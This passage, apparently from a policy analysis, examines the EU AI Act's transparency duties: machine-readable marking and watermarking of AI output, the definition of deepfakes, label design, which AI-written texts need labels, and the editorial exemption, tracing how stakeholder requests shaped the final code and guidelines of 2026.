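| Layers of marking | Several, no number | At least two | At least two; one for free-form text and some closed products | One layer: refused for most content |
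| Very short text | No exemption | Exempt, no threshold | Exempt below 200 tokens | Left to the guidelines |
| Publicly readable watermark | Not mandatory | Mandatory for audio, images and video | One of several routes to interoperability | Delete: largely met |
| Fingerprinting or logging | Mandatory where necessary | Optional | Optional | No duty to use it to fix current weaknesses: met |
| Marking built into models | Mandatory for model developers | Optional | Optional | Delete: refused |
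| Third-party marking tools | Tools must comply with the code | Suppliers must adhere to the code | Any supplier; the provider stays responsible | Drop the condition on suppliers: met |
| Keeping existing metadata | Mandatory | Mandatory as far as feasible | Mandatory as far as feasible, with wider exceptions | Delete: partly met |
| Record of each step in making the content | Mandatory where possible | Optional | Optional | Clarify that it is optional: met |
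| Button for adding visible labels | Mandatory, on by default | Optional | Optional | Delete: refused |
| Free detection tool | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory; small providers may charge heavy users | Make optional: refused |
| Forensic detection, which needs no mark | Mandatory for model developers | Optional | Optional | Delete: refused |
| Interoperable detection | Mandatory, by shared detector or information in the output | Mandatory, with cooperation on a common interface | Mandatory, with a choice of methods | Delete the duty to build a common interface: partly met |

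Most of the large reductions came between the first and second drafts. In March 2026, Bontcheva and colleagues explained that they had made measures voluntary where those measures went beyond the Act. Google then tried to have these voluntary measures deleted because it feared that regulators elsewhere would treat them as a standard. The experts kept them but, much as Google had requested, stated that optional measures are "not legally required". On fingerprinting and logging, the final code also adopts Google's suggestion that the rule cover only a company's own design and implementation.

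WITNESS had less success with its request that metadata include a mandatory record of the tools, models and operations involved, and exclude personal information by default. The final code only encourages providers to record the system, the company and the time of creation. It does advise them to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is necessary or a user requests it, and to store any such information separately from the AI mark.

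### Marking since the summer of 2026

Google had warned that the code might become too unattractive to sign, but on 24 July 2026 it announced that it was signing. In the announcement, Massin repeated the concern that more regulation could conflict with Europe's aims of competitiveness and simplification while the technology is still developing. She also wrote that Google was working with other companies, including OpenAI, Apple, Nvidia and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, to spread interoperable watermarking tools that use SynthID.

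If many companies adopt SynthID, detection becomes easier because one detector could recognise the output of several generators. But Google itself argued in its response to the second draft that relying on a few techniques makes the whole system more vulnerable. An attacker who learned to remove a widely used watermark could remove it from the output of every company that uses it.

The AI Omnibus gave providers of older systems until 2 December to start marking output, but deployers got no delay, as Freshfields pointed out in June. From August to December, an advertiser might therefore have to label a deepfake made with a generator that did not yet mark its output.

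The industry associations complained about this sequence in July, saying that the draft guidelines encouraged deployers to apply marking duties before December, although providers might not yet have equipped their systems to do so. They asked for enough time to comply but did not propose a date.

By 5 December the duty had applied to older systems for only three days, too short to judge how well providers were complying. Authorities also lack agreed tests. The European Commission (2026) planned to launch two task forces in September to share good practice and improve the techniques, and the AI Office may later endorse common test methods. Until it does, signatories test their marking against their own benchmarks and industry practice. WITNESS had asked for public summaries of the test results, but the final code requires signatories only to show their compliance documents to authorities that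 make a reasoned request.

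## Labelling deepfakes and AI-written text for people

The European Commission does not let deployers rely on the provider's hidden mark to meet their own labelling duty under Article 50(4), because ordinary viewers cannot read that mark without software. Much of the dispute was about which deepfakes and texts the duty covers.

### What counts as a deepfake

Under Article 3(60) of the AI Act, a deepfake is an image, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered. It must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and people must be likely to mistake it for genuine or true. The resemblance must be close, but the deployer need not intend to deceive. One of the European Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff on a good year.

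A video can be a deepfake even if it would mislead only some of its foreseeable viewers, such as children or elderly people. This test is stricter than the one for chatbots, whose providers consider an average member of the likely audience. Deployers do not have to consider people they had no reason to expect, such as outsiders who get hold of a company newsletter. Minor edits such as correcting colours or removing a passer-by usually do not create a deepfake, but substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may.

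The word "existing" in the definition of a deepfake caused the most trouble. Homo Digitalis objected to it in a reply to the consultation dated 8 October 2025, *Stakeholder consultation on transparency requirements for certain AI systems* (2025), which cited the definition as Article 3(61). The group argued that a realistic scene with no real counterpart might fall outside the definition and still deceive people just as well. It wanted the Commission to cover any realistically presented AI content that a reasonably attentive audience would probably take as authentic.

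By contrast, BSA and three other industry associations, in their letter of 3 July 2026 on the draft guidelines, asked to limit the definition to persons, objects, places, entities and events that "actually exist", because they feared that too many labels would tire users. They also wanted to exclude content made with the permission of the person it depicts.

On the associations' reading, a video of an invented minister announcing a new tax is not a deepfake unless it also shows something real, such as a recognisable ministry building. Homo Digitalis's proposal would cover it. With or without the building, the video would mislead viewers who don't know their ministers' names.

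A photograph of a flood that never happened is less clear-cut. Even the associations' reading could cover it if it shows a real railway station under water, because it then resembles an existing place, but not if the town is invented too. The need for a label would then depend on whether the image generator happened to reproduce a real place, which has little to do with how much harm the picture can do.

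In the third case, an advertiser uses an actor's cloned voice to recommend a car, with the actor's consent. Because the actor is a real person, only the proposed consent exception could exclude the advertisement from the definition. But the label is for listeners, and the actor's agreement with the advertiser does not stop them from believing that the actor spoke those words. Homo Digitalis did not discuss consent, but its test would cover the advertisement because the test depends only on what the audience would believe.

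Under the European Commission's final guidelines of July 2026, something counts as "existing" if it exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. The invented minister and the flood are therefore deepfakes if people might take them for real, but dragons and car-driving elephants are not. There is no exception for consent, and the Commission's examples of deepfakes include a celebrity influencer recreated for an advertisement and the cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters. If the actor's cloned voice spoke for a cartoon car instead, and nobody was deceived about who was speaking, the advertisement would probably fall outside the definition.

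Homo Digitalis thus got the substance of what it wanted. The associations got a wider definition than the one they had complained about, according to *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the European Outdoor Group, a trade body. According to the same comparison, the Commission now pays more attention to context, which helps advertisers to some extent. A real car against an AI-generated landscape needs no label as long as the advertisement does not mislead people about the car, but an AI image that makes a product look better than it is needs one.

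The Commission's reading makes the word "existing" almost redundant. The word excludes only things that nobody would believe in, which the requirement of false authenticity already excludes. Homo Digitalis had asked the Commission to "clarify or amend" the definition, but guidelines cannot amend a law. A deployer fined over an invented minister would have a respectable argument in court. The Commission would have a serious reply, that the article is meant to prevent deception, so the point will remain uncertain until the Court of Justice rules on it.

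### Art, satire and fiction

A deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work still needs a disclosure, but one that does not spoil the work. The European Commission applies this rule to films with digitally rejuvenated actors, music that imitates a living artist's style, and a humorous fake picture of a politician that is clearly meant as criticism. It does not apply the rule to a synthetic influencer who merely demonstrates a sponsored product, or to realistic AI-made Holocaust scenes on social media. The ordinary disclosure rule applies if the audience could be unsure what kind of work it is.

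The dispute was over advertising. BSA and the other associations wanted to remove the draft guidelines' test of a "primarily informative or commercial purpose". The final version excludes only content that is "exclusively" informative or commercial, so an advertisement that tells an evidently fictional story can qualify. Documentaries are less likely to qualify. The Commission accepts that some may count as evidently creative, but it also states that the informative side always prevails where a deepfake both informs and entertains, and almost all documentaries inform.

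The timing of the disclosure is also unclear. The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) raised this in its June 2026 reply on the draft guidelines, *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission in Bezug auf einen Entwurf für Leitlinien*. It noted that if people must be informed no later than their first exposure, a film cannot wait until the closing credits, which leaves little room for a discreet notice. The code that the European Commission published the same month keeps the first-exposure deadline but lists end credits as a possible place for the notice. A cautious distributor would use the opening credits or the film's description on the streaming service. For cinemas and exhibitions, the code allows a notice at the entrance, on the ticket or in a leaflet.

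### What the label has to look like

In the second draft of the code, which the European Commission (2026) released in March, the experts proposed a voluntary EU label that anyone could use for free. Google welcomed the move away from a compulsory icon but objected to most of the surrounding rules. It wanted deployers to choose a suitable disclosure for each context, based on factors such as the length and size of the content.

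| Subject | Google's objection to the second draft | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A fixed minimum ratio is too rigid | No figure; the label must be readable and recognisable |
| Position | Labels on or in the content cause clutter; allow overlays and labels beside it | On or in the content, or an overlay that appears to be on it |
| Later sharing | A label that must travel with the content involves an endless chain of other companies | Deployers are encouraged to work with distributors to preserve it |
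| Video | Repeated labels go beyond "first exposure" | At the start, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions |
| Audio | Repeated disclaimers obstruct live broadcasts | Spoken disclaimer at the start; reminders where appropriate |
| Single words and brief phrases | A notice is disproportionate and confusing | Notice still required, but it can be in the user interface |
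| Creative works | Let deployers choose, including a notice behind a click | Flexible placement, but people must notice it without clicking |

Google's argument about repetition is weak. Article 50(5) requires disclosure only by the time of first exposure, but that time differs for each viewer. Google complained that repeated labels would disturb people who watch a livestream intermittently, but they are the people most likely to have missed the label at the start. Its argument about clutter is stronger. A short vertical video has little free space, and other laws may require additional labels. The final code calls for enough space between labels but doesn't cover cases where there is no room. Google also predicted that intrusive labels would drive users towards content from less compliant sources, but offered no evidence.

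In their July letter, the associations asked the Commission to accept layered designs, in which an icon, a contextual menu or a product detail section carries the information. A visible icon that leads to further details is acceptable, but a disclosure that people find only by searching through menus is not.

Deployers who sign the code may design their own label, but its main visual element must be the capital letters "AI", unless national language law requires another version. The EU icon comes in three variants: the letters alone, the letters with "generated", and the letters with "modified". The European Commission reports in the code that, in user tests in several member states, all the designs were easy to notice and those with a word were significantly clearer. The code gives no sample sizes or scores for these tests. It still only encourages signatories to add the word, so the same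 two letters can label both a photograph with one altered face and a wholly invented scene.

Musiikintekijät, the association of Finnish composers, lyricists and arrangers, commented on the draft guidelines on 3 June 2026 in *Stakeholder consultation on the draft Guidelines on the transparency requirements* (2026). It asked how to mark works in which a human wrote the song and AI supplied only the voice. It feared that human work wrongly labelled as AI-made would lose legal protection or income. It wanted labels that stay visible and that nobody can remove, and a clear statement that a label has no bearing on copyright.

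The European Commission granted the last request: a label on a deepfake does not affect whether the content qualifies for copyright protection. Signatories to the code must also review substantiated reports of wrong labels and correct breaches without undue delay. This helps a composer only when a signatory made the mistake. The code provides no remedy if a streaming service that has not signed it puts an AI label on a human recording.

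### Which texts need a label

The labelling duty for AI-written text depends on the phrase "matters of public interest", which Homo Digitalis called too vague in October 2025. It worried most about a narrow reading, limited to elections and government, that would leave out public health, the environment and corporate wrongdoing. It wanted the Commission to follow the European courts' case law on public debate and to add a test of effect, so that the duty would apply to text likely to influence public opinion or civic decisions among a reasonably broad audience.

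Such a test would focus the duty on texts that matter, but publishers would have to predict a text's influence before publishing it. A report on a town council, for example, might change nothing or start a local campaign. Homo Digitalis also wanted to cover AI text that is "materially indistinguishable from human-authored public discourse". Most competent AI text now fits that description, so this addition would bring back much of what the first test left out.

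The European Commission chose a test based on subject matter instead. It covers politics, public services, justice, fundamental rights, security, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. Examples include a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease, a listed company's reports to investors, and a storm warning on social media. The rule excludes fantasy novels and product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health or sustainability. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user is also excluded because nobody has published it.

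Homo Digitalis's fear of a narrow reading therefore did not come true. Deutscher Anwaltverein made the opposite complaint in June 2026, that almost any political, economic or social text could fall under the draft's definition. It asked whether a university course advertised by the German armed forces would count, and whether a text needs 500 readers or 5,000 before it is "published". The final guidelines leave both questions open. They refer to a "fairly large number" of unrelated readers and exclude texts on a company's internal network.

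### The editorial exemption

The exemption requires a genuine human check as well as someone with editorial responsibility. The European Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and examine the substance, including at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough, nor is having a second AI system check the first. Deutscher Anwaltverein had asked what the draft meant by a "superficial" review, and these examples give a partial answer.

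Under the code, media companies that are subject to editorial standards and media regulation can rely on their existing procedures when they use the exemption. Other signatories that use it, such as a company publishing a sustainability report or a research centre running a blog, need a policy that names the person responsible and describes the staff and organisational measures behind the review.

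In spring 2026, Google asked the experts to delete this commitment. It argued that the Act requires no such paperwork, that deployers should be free to prove their case if a regulator challenges them, and that the code should at most encourage them to have a policy. It also saw no legal basis for publishing the contact details of whoever has editorial responsibility.

The experts kept the policy but added that signatories do not have to document the review of individual texts. This removes the heaviest burden and also the most useful evidence, since an authority can see that a company employs reviewers but not whether one of them read a particular article. Google lost its argument over contact details in the code, and the guidelines also expect them from everyone who uses the exemption, whether or not they have signed the code. An existing legal notice on a website is enough.

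For example, a local newspaper gives an AI system the minutes of a council meeting and receives an article about the closure of a swimming pool. An editor compares the draft with the minutes, corrects the number of votes and approves it. The publisher holds editorial responsibility and lists its details on its website. The article therefore needs no label, even if AI wrote nearly every sentence.

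If the editor had only tidied the grammar, the newspaper would have to place a label near the headline or at the top of the text. The same applies if the website's software rewrites the article after approval, because any substantive change by AI at that stage cancels the exemption. An automatic summary above the article and an AI translation each need their own review or label.

The exemption covers only text. If the newspaper illustrates the story with a realistic AI picture of the drained pool, it must label the picture even if the editor checked it carefully. If it offers the article as audio in the cloned voice of a well-known presenter, it must disclose that too.

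The extent of the leniency towards the media is less clear. The Commission allows media companies to rely on their existing processes but also calls fact-checking a minimum. Many newsrooms publish agency reports after a quick read by the editor on duty. A newspaper that treats AI drafts the same way is following its existing processes but may not be doing the review the guidelines describe.

### Who does not have to label anything

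The video of the invented minister from the first example needs a label if a lobby group's staff made it. An influencer who regularly earns money from videos is also a deployer. But a private person who makes the same video and posts it for fun or out of political conviction does not have to label it. The European Commission expressly exempts deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. Under the May 2026 draft, a deepfake made available to the public would not have counted as purely personal activity. The final guidelines do not explain the change.

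A social network that only carries the video has no labelling duty under Article 50 either. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help users detect AI content. Musiikintekijät warned in June that the whole framework could fail if platforms had no clear responsibility to keep labels intact.

A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks. One measure they may choose is to put prominent labels on deceptively realistic content, whether or not it was made with AI. The generator's provider must still mark the private user's video in a machine-readable way, so a platform could check for the mark and add a visible label, although Article 50 does not require platforms to check.
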